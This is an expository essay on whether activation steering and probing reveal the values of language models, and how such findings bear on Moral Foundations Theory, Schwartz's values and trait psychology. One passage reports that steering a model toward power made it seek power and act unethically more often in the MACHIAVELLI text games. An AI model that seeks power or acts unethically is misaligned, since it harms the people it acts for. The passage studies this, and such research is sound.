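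Pushing a model toward care should make it describe itself as more liberal, but this happened in only four of the 14 models. Yu and colleagues suggest that a single question is a noisy measure and that training discourages assistants from taking political positions. The second explanation cannot account for the results from the seven base models, which have had no such training. Four of them became slightly more conservative.

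### Values or vocabulary

A questionnaire about authority covers obedience, tradition and respect. A direction computed from texts about authority presumably makes those ideas more prominent in the model's processing, which may lead the model to rate obedience higher without valuing it more.

The way Yu and colleagues built their directions makes this worry more serious. Their scenarios describe violations, such as a girl smirking when a stranger drops a phone, so the care direction points toward texts about people being hurt. Yet adding it makes models rate care as more important. This result is easier to explain if the direction represents the topic of care than if it represents support for care.

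Yu and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders to break their directions down into features. In the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, the features closest to the authority direction include one for organizational management and one for job titles containing the word "assistant". One of the features closest to the fairness direction responds to discussions of the strength of evidence in medical studies. Adding the ten closest features moved the questionnaire answers more than adding the original direction did in 17 of 20 cases, so features that respond to a topic can evidently change a model's stated values.

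Value directions do more than promote particular English words, because they also work in other languages. Han and colleagues computed directions for Schwartz's ten values from English conversations and used them to steer Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on questionnaires in five languages. The average effect was 1.7 to 2.2 points on a six-point scale, and it was still 1.3 to 2.0 points in Korean. The directions could still promote a concept without making the model value it, and some make words for the value more likely in other languages too. A test that separates valuing from mentioning has to present choices that never name the value.

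### Effects on what a model writes

Choosing statements from a list is an easier test than writing free text, where the model has to bring up the value on its own. Frising and Balcells steered Llama 3.3 70B along their direction for extraversion and had it choose five statements about itself from a list of ten. As they steered more strongly, the model switched from mostly introverted statements to mostly extraverted ones. But when the prompt also described an extraverted character, steering had no effect at any strength they tried, and the model kept choosing statements that fit the description.

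They then had the steered model answer open questions, for example about a difficult decision or an unhappy customer. They read the answers and judged that the steering had little effect, but they did not score the answers, so they could have missed a subtle change. They also added the direction only at the last token of the prompt, and its influence may have faded as the model wrote.

Other experiments have changed free text considerably. In *The Straight and Narrow*, Hu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used pairs of sentences that share a neutral opening but have a virtuous or a vicious ending. In one pair, a speaker at an animal shelter either volunteers out of compassion or ignores the animals out of apathy. For each foundation, they subtracted the average activation for vicious endings from the average for virtuous endings to get a direction. Because both endings have the same topic, the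 direction should capture good versus bad treatment of animals rather than animals in general.

Hu and colleagues added these directions to a Llama-3.1 model while it continued neutral openings. GPT-5 judged more than 85% of the continuations virtuous under strong positive steering, and fewer than 20% under equally strong negative steering. In one story about an injured bird, the unsteered model wrote that the bird was a sign of something wrong, while the steered model had a little girl pick it up to help it.

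This is a large effect on text that need not mention any moral keyword, but it does not show that the five foundations have separate effects. GPT-5 judged only whether a continuation was virtuous or vicious, so a single direction from bad to good could explain the results for all five. The internal measurements by Hu and colleagues partly support this explanation. They used a probe that distinguishes ten categories, the virtuous and vicious sides of each foundation. Each direction strengthened the signal for its own virtue, but the fairness and loyalty directions also strengthened the signal for respect for authority, and all five directions weakened the signal for degradation.

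Stories are also poor evidence of their author's character. When the loyalty direction changes a fictional coach from one who calls his team losers to one who urges them to work together, it changes the coach's character but not necessarily the model's, since an author can write either coach without becoming a different person.

Han and colleagues come closer to testing the model's own conduct. Adding their directions at every token made the values more prominent in free-form answers by about one point on a ten-point scale. They also tested steered models on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text-based games that records how often a player seeks power or behaves unethically. Steering toward power increased both, and steering toward benevolence reduced both. The games require decisions, so this result is hard to explain by vocabulary alone. It shows that the directions can influence decisions, but not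 what an unsteered model's decisions depend on.

### Information a model has but does not use

A probe can succeed even if the model doesn't use the information the probe reads. *Decoded but Unused* (Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz, ICML 2026) reports a case of this involving moral framing, the way a description presents an event. A report might present the same layoffs as a betrayal of loyal workers or as the rescue of a company, and language models change their moral verdicts in response.

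In the pretrained model, a linear probe could read the framing from the activations, but the framing had no causal effect on the model's judgment. In the instruction-tuned version, the same representation did affect the judgment. The alignment between the framing direction and the direction behind the judgment was 8.4 times as large as at the same layer of the pretrained model. Konrad and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning changed how the model reads out a representation it already had.

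In the toy model, this would mean that the verdict did not depend on the third number at first but later did, while the number itself stayed the same. But the ratio of 8.4 is weak evidence about the strength of the final connection, because a cosine that rises from 0.01 to 0.084 has grown by the same factor as one that rises from 0.1 to 0.84.

Yu and colleagues could steer every base model they tried. That result and this one may both be right despite their apparent conflict, because framing is not a moral foundation. The experiments also show different things. Adding a direction shows that later layers can respond to it, possibly at strengths that ordinary text never produces. Showing that a judgment depends on the direction requires removing the direction and seeing whether the judgment changes. Subtracting the direction isn't the same as removing it, because subtraction can push the activation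 past neutral to the opposite side.

A probe's robustness to noise also doesn't show that the model uses the direction. Reblitz-Richardson added random noise to stored activations and measured how much was needed to push a foundation probe's accuracy below 60%. The probes for OLMo-2 1B withstood about 2.3 times as much noise as those for OLMoE-1B-7B, though the ratio fell to about 1.2 when he scaled the noise to the size of each model's activations. The model never continues its computation from the noisy activations, so the test measures how easily an observer can recover the category from them.

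### Steering without the predicted geometry

Successful steering does not show that a direction captures the meaning of a value. Abootorabi and colleagues found that their difference-based and behavior-based directions promoted the intended value about equally well, although the difference-based directions partly follow Schwartz's circle and the behavior-based ones do not.

One shortcut might be to favor human-sounding answers. The test made the model choose between a value-laden answer and a machine-written neutral one, so a direction that did only this would score well on all 20 values.

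Abootorabi and colleagues then measured side effects by steering toward each value in turn and recording the change in accuracy on the other 19, which gave 380 results for each method. Some directions are stronger overall, and some values are easier to promote, so they subtracted the row and column averages to isolate the effect specific to each pair. This step would also remove a general preference for human-sounding answers.

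Steering toward one value with the difference-based directions tended to promote its neighbors on the circle and suppress its opposites. The remaining effects of the behavior-based directions had almost no relation to the circle. Some of the transfer to neighbors could come from arguments that have several labels. But both kinds of method learned from the same texts, so this overlap in labels cannot easily explain why only one kind produced the pattern.

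The link between geometry and side effects is less precise than the contrast suggests. Across seven methods and two models, the fit to the circle predicted orderly side effects better than accuracy on the target value did, but its correlation was only 0.06 higher for the circular pattern and 0.18 higher for the pattern of larger groups. With so few methods, most of the correlation may come from the gap between the two kinds of method. Each value also had only about 20 test questions. Still, the geometry helps to predict what else will change when someone changes one value.

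### What instruction tuning does to the geometry

Instruction tuning appears to strengthen moral geometry in some studies and weaken it in others. Grouping the results by model family removes much of this disagreement.

| Effect of instruction tuning on | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation of moral from non-moral Reddit posts (Yu and colleagues) | Care up by 0.35 | Sanctity up by 0.25 | Down for all five foundations in Qwen2.5-7B |
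| Slope of questionnaire answers under steering (Yu and colleagues) | From 0.41 to 1.42 | From 0.13 to 2.62 | Two to four times lower in all four Qwen pairs |
| Fit of value directions to Schwartz's circle (Abootorabi and colleagues) | Not tested | Not tested | Weaker for every method in Qwen3.5-9B |

The weaker value circle comes from a Qwen model, and the moral foundations also became less separable and steerable in Qwen models, so it would be premature to conclude that instruction tuning in general erodes the structure of values. Konrad and colleagues found that instruction tuning connects a moral representation to the model's judgment, which fits the Llama and Mistral columns better than the Qwen column.

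Lower steerability doesn't necessarily mean that the representation is more weakly connected to the answers, though. If a model puts nearly all its probability on one rating, steering it slightly will hardly change its average rating. This may be happening in the three instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models, whose answers to the question about political views were unchanged to three decimal places. A fairer comparison would measure the change in the model's scores for each rating before they are converted into probabilities.

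### Default values and prompted values

A model can express a value by default or because someone has told it to. Han and colleagues derive two directions for each value, a default one from the model's normal answers and a prompted one from its answers when instructed to express the value. The two directions overlap but are not the same.

In English, steering the model with the default direction raised questionnaire scores by 1.86 points on average, and steering with the prompted direction raised them by 2.44. Han and colleagues then removed from each direction the part that lies along the other. After that, the default direction raised scores by only 0.23 points, while the prompted direction still raised them by 1.31.

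That extra strength seems to come largely from following instructions and repeating keywords. Adding the average difference between the prompted and default directions made models better at following instructions about grammatical gender in translation, a task unrelated to Schwartz's values. When Han and colleagues steered toward achievement, the prompted direction led to frequent use of "achievement", "growth" and "goals", while the default direction led to "work", "project" and "high".

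Individual neurons show the same contrast. Neurons specific to default achievement respond to personal projects, effort and setbacks, even in texts that never mention achievement, while those specific to prompted security respond to words like "warning" and "threat".

In free-form answers, the prompted remainder loses its advantage. It adds 0.52 points on a ten-point scale, compared with 0.57 for the default remainder. Its advantage on the questionnaire seems to come from keywords, since a questionnaire that names a value may give higher scores to directions that make the model more likely to use that name.

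The default direction is closer to what people mean by character, because it comes from what the model does without being told. But it does not measure how much weight the model gives the value. Han and colleagues would get a direction for achievement even if only one answer in 50 expressed it. The direction does not show how often the model gives such answers, or what it chooses when achievement conflicts with something else.

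### What the geometry says about character

High decodability means that a model represents a category. A model needs to represent cruelty both to avoid it and to play a convincing villain, so decodability doesn't show whether the model is for or against cruelty. It can still help someone monitor a model, since a probe might show that a conversation has turned to betrayal.

Dimensionality measures how finely the model distinguishes the categories. If care and loyalty have different directions, the model could give them different weights, and a developer could try to change one without changing the other. If the directions for loyalty and authority nearly coincide, as they do in the models Yu and colleagues studied, strengthening one will probably strengthen the other. Neither case shows that the model gives these concerns any weight.

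The relations between a model's value directions support a stronger claim about how its behavior would change. If the directions follow Schwartz's circle, pushing the model toward benevolence will probably also make it favor universalism more and power less. But Schwartz meant the circle to describe how values relate in everyone. A monk and a ruthless businessman can agree that benevolence conflicts with power and differ only in which they put first, so a model whose directions fit the circle perfectly could have the priorities of either.

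Researchers have to observe a model's choices to find out what it values. They could present many situations in which, for example, loyalty to a friend conflicts with obedience to an employer, without naming either value. If the model consistently sided with the friend, they could check whether removing the loyalty direction eliminated the preference and whether removing random directions left it intact. They would also need to repeat the test with the model playing different characters. One character description was enough to cancel Frising and Balcells' steering, so a preference that appears only in the default assistant belongs to that role and may not belong to the model in general.

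## What a match or mismatch says about the psychological theory

Whether a structure found in a model's activations also describes people is a separate question from what the model values. The case for using models as evidence about people goes like this:

1. Language models learn from text that people wrote.
2. That text carries the structure of moral thought.
3. Training preserves this structure in the model's activations.
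4. Therefore, if the activations have the structure that a theory predicts, the theory gains support.

Base models learn mostly from human text, but instruction-tuned models often also learn from text that other models wrote. The people who wrote the human text aren't a representative sample of humanity. Yu and colleagues warn that training on mostly English text can tilt models toward the values of Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies. The training text also includes psychology, so a model may group loyalty with authority because it learned that grouping from textbooks.

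The claim that language carries the structure of moral thought is plausible, since people use language to teach norms and argue about them. But they write mostly about what is disputed or surprising, and rarely argue for norms that nearly everyone accepts. Hoover, Horton and Dehghani, in *The Meanings of Morality*, tested the claim using a neural network simpler than a large language model. They applied factor analysis to the lists of numbers the network had learned for moral words, as a psychologist would to questionnaire answers. They first checked that the method could recover a concept from words that exemplify it. They then tested the factors of Moral Foundations Theory, and finally looked for structure in participants' free responses without assuming the theory. The structure they found only partly matches the theory.

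It's also uncertain how much of the structure survives training. A model learns whatever helps it predict the next word, and knowing a text's topic helps a great deal. Differences in topic could hide a moral distinction in the activations, or be mistaken for one.

Even if the activations preserve the structure of moral thought, a match supports a theory only against rivals that predicted something else. Suppose the probability of finding separable directions for the foundations is 95% if pluralism is true and 90% if the harm theory is true. Finding them should then raise an undecided reader's confidence in pluralism from 50% to about 51%. The order of values around Schwartz's circle is much less likely to appear by chance, so finding it would be stronger evidence.

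### Trait ratings and the meanings of words

In 1965 the anthropologist Roy D'Andrade warned that scientists easily "confuse propositions about the world with propositions about language", and argued that personality psychologists had done so. *Roy G. D'Andrade* (Shweder, 2020), a memoir by a former collaborator, explains his argument. Psychologists ask people to rate others from memory, hoping to learn which traits go together in behavior. D'Andrade suspected that the raters mostly report which words have similar meanings. "Talkative", "adventurous" and "sociable" are similar in this way, so someone who remembers a friend as sociable will probably rate him as talkative too. A factor called extraversion then appears in the ratings, even if talkative people are no more adventurous than anyone else.

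Shweder and D'Andrade called this the systematic distortion hypothesis. It predicts that records of actual behavior will be much less orderly than ratings. For example, raters treat seeking help, seeking attention and seeking physical closeness as signs of a single trait, dependency. But Shweder notes that the children who often ask their teacher for help are typically not the ones who seek attention or closeness.

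Romer and Revelle (1984), in *Personality Traits*, describe the evidence for the hypothesis before disputing it. Shweder and D'Andrade had reviewed seven studies in which observers recorded people's behavior as it happened and later rated the same people from memory. The correlations among the ratings matched the similarity of the words at 0.75 on average, while those in the recorded behavior matched it at only 0.26 and matched the later ratings at about 0.25.

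Romer and Revelle blame the way the observers recorded behavior. The observers typically ticked only the category that best fit an act, so an act that was both dominant and extraverted could be scored 1 for "dominant" and 0 for "extraverted". If there are eight categories and each gets the same number of ticks, the correlation between any two is −1/7, whatever the categories mean. The same arithmetic makes centred directions look opposed.

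To test their explanation, they showed eight graduate students 32 sentences about eight fictional men, such as "Rick was self-confident at the meeting". Four students chose which of eight traits best described each sentence, and the other four rated each sentence on all eight traits. Afterwards, all the students rated the men from memory. The table shows how closely the resulting correlation patterns agree.

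| Comparison | Students who chose one trait | Students who rated all eight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate records and word meanings | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Memory ratings and word meanings | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Immediate records and memory ratings | 0.45 | 0.91 |

The signs of distortion appear only among the students who had to choose one trait, so the recording method can produce them. But the experiment can't show that real people's behavior is organized the way trait words are, because it was tiny, its sentences already contained trait words, and the design made each man behave consistently. Romer and Revelle accept that consistency might disappear across different situations.

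Semin and Greenslade propose in *Differential Contributions of Linguistic Factors to Memory-Based Ratings* that similarity of meaning affects ratings on trait adjectives but not ratings on verbs for particular acts. If something similar holds for language models, directions from sentences about specific acts are better evidence about a psychological theory than directions from trait words.

In a recent analysis, Leising, Borgstede and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Judgments on Different Person-Descriptive Attributes Correlate With One Another?*, distinguish five reasons why ratings of two characteristics might correlate:

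- One cause produces both, as when a brain injury causes headaches and dizziness.
- One characteristic leads to the other, as when someone who often gets into fights keeps losing jobs.
- The words share part of their meaning. "Punctual" and "reliable" both depend on how late someone tends to be.
- Raters describe people they like in flattering terms, so they call friends joyful and enemies jealous.
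- Some raters give high ratings to everything.

Only the first two causes concern how characteristics go together in people. A model could learn everything on this list from text except the habit of giving high ratings, since writers also describe the characters they like as both brave and honest. So when a model's trait directions match human ratings, as Geng and colleagues found, we can't tell from the match which of these causes is responsible.

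### Surveys that an algorithm can predict

People's answers to questions about themselves correlate partly because the questions are related in meaning. Anyone who agrees that today is Monday will agree that tomorrow is Tuesday, but this correlation isn't evidence about their psychology. Arnulf, Larsen and colleagues (2014), in *Predicting Survey Responses*, use this example to introduce the semantic theory of survey response, which holds that correlations between answers come largely from the meanings of the questions. For example, someone who says they like working at a company will probably also say they don't want to quit.

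The test of the theory used surveys about leadership, motivation and work outcomes. One algorithm had learned from newspapers, business magazines and press releases which words appear in similar contexts. Another relied on a lexical database compiled by linguists. Without using any survey answers, the algorithms estimated how similar the questions were, and these estimates explained 60 to 86% of the variation in the response patterns.

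Arnulf, Olsson and Nimon (2024) review a decade of this research in *Measuring the menu, not the food*. They point out that respondents in the 2014 study were Norwegians who read the leadership questionnaire in Norwegian, while the algorithm used the English wording. In another study, a respondent's first four or five answers to the questionnaire were enough to predict the next 40 fairly precisely. They conclude that much psychological research measures how people represent a subject (the menu) instead of the subject itself (the food).

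The 2014 algorithms failed on a Big Five personality test. Arnulf and colleagues had expected this, because test designers sometimes avoid near-synonymous questions. Newer algorithms do much better. *Rethinking psychometrics through LLMs* reports that for 30 of the 50 items in a Big Five questionnaire, the item closest in meaning is also the one most strongly correlated with it in people's answers. For about 82% of items, the most strongly correlated item is among the three closest in meaning, compared with 6% by chance. The earlier failure may therefore have had more to do with the algorithms than with personality.

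This criticism has good replies. The meaning of survey questions can predict that someone who likes her job will want to stay, but not whether she likes it. *The failing measurement of attitudes* (Arnulf, Larsen and colleagues, 2018) itself describes answers as a mixture of people's attitudes and the survey's semantic structure.

Words may also be similar partly because the behaviors they describe occur together. This is part of the reasoning behind using trait words. *SEMbeddings* makes this point when discussing language models, but adds that models cannot directly detect social, environmental or genetic reasons why answers vary together.

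Liu (2026), in *What are we really measuring?*, sensibly suggests that a questionnaire is suspect when it predicts nothing beyond what word associations can explain. If scores on a loyalty scale predict who stands by a friend in trouble, the scale measures something about people.

When a model trained on text agrees with a questionnaire, then, the agreement alone neither confirms the theory nor discredits the questionnaire. The two are not independent witnesses, because the meanings of the words influence both. Researchers can estimate how much of the agreement comes from this shared influence. Geng and colleagues found a correlation of 0.77 between the model's trait relations and those in human ratings. Suppose that a simple measure of word similarity correlated at 0.8 with each. The correlation remaining after removing word similarity would be

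(0.77 − 0.8 × 0.8) / (1 − 0.8²) = 0.36

If word similarity correlated at 0.88 with each, controlling for it would leave essentially nothing. This control is stricter than that of Geng and colleagues, who dropped near-synonyms. It would be too strict if the words are alike because the behaviors go together, which researchers can only find out by observing behavior. For the moral foundations, they could record whether people who refuse to cheat also tend to share, obey rules and keep promises.

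### Differences between people and relations between concepts

The factors in questionnaire data describe how people differ, whereas the angles between directions describe how one model relates concepts. These two structures can disagree completely, even if all the measurements are perfect. Suppose four people rate how important three moral concerns are to them, from 1 to 7:

| | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
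|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| Ben | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Chloe | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Dev | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Suppose also that a model with three numbers per text has the direction (0.8, 0.6, 0) for loyalty, (0.6, 0.8, 0) for authority and (0, 0, 1) for purity. The results are then:

| Pair | Correlation across people | Cosine in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty and authority | 0 | 0.96 |
| Authority and purity | 1 | 0 |
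| Loyalty and purity | 0 | 0 |

A psychologist would be right to group authority with purity and leave loyalty on its own, and someone studying the model would be right to group authority with loyalty instead, leaving purity on its own. A strict religious upbringing might make people care more about both authority and purity, even though obeying an officer and avoiding forbidden food have little in common as topics. Loyalty and authority might be close in the model because texts about both describe teams, armies and families.

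Text could still reflect some of the structure found across people. If people who value authority also write about purity, the two subjects will often appear together, and a model may learn the association. Experiments would be needed to find out how strongly this affects the angles between directions.

Researchers can also treat models as the respondents. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) asked 21 models from six companies to rate how wrong the acts in 116 short scenarios were. Kirgis averaged each model's ratings for each foundation and correlated the averages across models. Loyalty, authority and sanctity had the strongest correlations with one another, as the theory predicts for the binding foundations. Care and fairness, which the theory groups together as individualizing foundations, were not strongly correlated, and care correlated strongly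 with sanctity and authority. Kirgis attributes the unexpected correlations to companies' efforts to prevent toxic output.

Most of the models that Yu and colleagues studied represent sanctity differently from loyalty and authority. Kirgis's result does not contradict this, because models that condemn disloyalty more strongly can also condemn impurity more strongly, even if each model represents the two quite differently. Models from the same company also have similar training, so his 21 models provide less evidence than 21 unrelated respondents would.

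Researchers could connect the two structures by having a model read essays by several hundred people and scoring each essay along the foundation directions. Correlations between the scores across authors would describe differences between people, and researchers could compare them with the same authors' questionnaire answers. They would need to assign the essay topics so that the scores don't merely reflect what each person chose to write about.

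### Texts written to fit the theory

Most of these studies use texts written to illustrate the theory's own categories, such as the moral foundations vignettes. In one that Kirgis quotes, an employee jokes with competitors about his company's bad year (loyalty). In another, a girl takes the car after her curfew against her father's orders (authority). In a third, a man has sex with a frozen chicken before cooking it (sanctity). A reader with no moral opinions could sort these by subject, into business, family, and sex and food.

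The problem gets worse when a language model writes the texts, as it did for most of the material that Yu and colleagues and Reblitz-Richardson used. The model's training data probably included descriptions of Moral Foundations Theory, including the claim that loyalty, authority and sanctity bind groups together, so it may write about groups in texts on all three. If another model then represents those texts similarly, the similarity would reflect the theory's influence on the model that wrote them.

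High decodability does not support the particular list of moral foundations that a researcher starts with. A language model could write 40 sentence pairs for each of six invented foundations, such as wrongs committed at home, at work, at school, on the road, in shops and online, and probes would probably detect all six almost perfectly.

A theory's predictions can still fail on texts written to fit it. Reblitz-Richardson's sentences came from a model whose training data probably described the individualizing and binding groups, yet the groups did not appear in OLMo-2 1B. Finding a predicted relation between categories is therefore better evidence for the theory than finding the categories themselves, though it would be stronger if the texts were independent of the theory.

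Using Reddit posts solves only part of the problem, because annotators still sorted the posts into the theory's categories, even though the people who wrote them were not illustrating a theory. Hoover and colleagues avoid this by using free responses. The human side of Geng and colleagues' comparison also avoids it, since it did not start from a personality theory.

### What a failed prediction could mean

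Both a match and a mismatch can have causes unrelated to the theory. For example, if a model's directions for care and fairness are no closer to each other than to the directions for the other foundations, Moral Foundations Theory might be wrong about people, but there are other possible explanations.

| What may be at fault | What may have happened | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The theory | People don't see care and fairness as especially similar either | Ask people how similar the same texts are |
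| The training text | It covers too few societies, or seldom discusses some of the concerns | Compare models trained on different languages and sources |
| The probe | It had too few examples, or detected the topic | Apply the same method to categories with an obvious grouping |
| The translation into geometry | The theory says which concerns the same people share, not which texts are alike | Test differences between people as well |

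When the geometry doesn't match the theory's prediction, a supporter can always blame something other than the theory, and will sometimes be right. But the same objection has to apply to a match. If 40 sentence pairs per foundation are too few to refute the grouping, they are also too few to confirm it, and if training on English text makes a mismatch unreliable, it makes a match unreliable too. Researchers should check for these problems before they know whether the prediction succeeded, so that the problems aren't raised only when it fails.

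### How much order people show

A model should not have to fit a theory better than people do. The human evidence Yu and colleagues cite only partly fits Moral Foundations Theory, because the two groups of foundations do not always appear and the relations between foundations vary across societies.

The theory's list of foundations also changed in 2023, when Atari and colleagues divided fairness into equality and proportionality. If a language model had separated texts about equality from texts about merit in 2022, researchers might have counted this as a failure to represent fairness, but the same result would have been a success a year later.

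Brain imaging also finds both overlap and difference. Yu and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Hopp and colleagues that associates the foundations with distinct patterns of neural activity. They also cite work in which different moral concerns activate overlapping brain areas but multivariate pattern analysis can still distinguish them. This method trains a classifier on activity across many small parts of the brain, much as a linear probe is trained on a model's activations. It has the same limitation as probing, because different patterns for cruelty and betrayal are compatible with both pluralism and the harm theory.

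*Emergent Moral Representations in Large Language Models* compares language models directly with the human brain. A classifier could use activity patterns in the posterior cingulate cortex, a region toward the back of the brain's inner surface, to reliably distinguish the moral foundations. The similarities between these patterns aligned most strongly with the similarities between patterns in the models' middle layers, which also predicted how wrong people judged acts to be.

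The alignment between brains and models suggests that both respond to some of the same differences between texts. But both presumably respond to whether a story is about a family, a workplace or a dead animal, and these subjects differ between moral foundations. The comparison would be stronger evidence about morality if the alignment remained after researchers controlled for similarity in topic and wording.

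Human data also set a standard for how closely a model should match the theory. Suppose people rate how similar various wrongs are, and their ratings correlate at 0.5 with the pattern that Moral Foundations Theory predicts. A model that reproduced those ratings perfectly would also score 0.5. A model that scored 0.9 would match the theory more closely than it matched people, most likely because it had learned the theory from text.

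### A fair test

A fair test would compare several theories on the same material, which none of them had influenced. It could work like this:

1. Ask people in several countries to describe, in their own words, something they saw that they thought was wrong. Don't mention any theory. Choose 120 of the acts at random, translate them where necessary, and write a neutral version of each that keeps the setting and the people.
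2. Ask other people how similar the acts are, morally speaking. There are 7,140 pairs, so if each person judges 100 pairs, about 360 people can provide five judgments of every pair.
3. Have supporters of each theory predict how similar every pair should be, without seeing the activations or the human judgments. A supporter of morality-as-cooperation would first assign each act to one of the seven problems of cooperation. A supporter of dyadic morality might predict similarity from who harmed whom and how badly.
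4. Publish the predictions, the models, the layers and the method of analysis, along with the results that would count as failure.
5. Subtract the activation for each neutral version from the activation for its act. Measure how similar the differences are for every pair of acts, and correlate these similarities with each theory's predictions. Use several base models from different developers.

Theories with more categories have more ways to fit by chance, so each theory needs its own baseline. For Moral Foundations Theory, researchers would randomly reassign the 120 acts to groups of the same sizes thousands of times and see how often a random grouping fits as well as the theory's own.

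Almost any sensible way of sorting the acts will match the model's similarities better than a random grouping, so the test also needs sensible groupings that have nothing to do with moral theory, such as where each act took place. Suppose the model's similarities correlated at 0.30 with the foundations, 0.24 with morality-as-cooperation and 0.31 with the settings. Both theories might easily beat random groupings, but the model would be organizing the acts by setting at least as much as by either theory.

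If one theory clearly did better than the others and the settings, that would support it as a description of how moral language is organized. It would have support as a description of how people think about morality only if it also best fit the human similarity judgments. To test its claims about differences between people, researchers would also need many people to rate how wrong each of the 120 acts is, and would then check whether the ratings vary together as the theory predicts.
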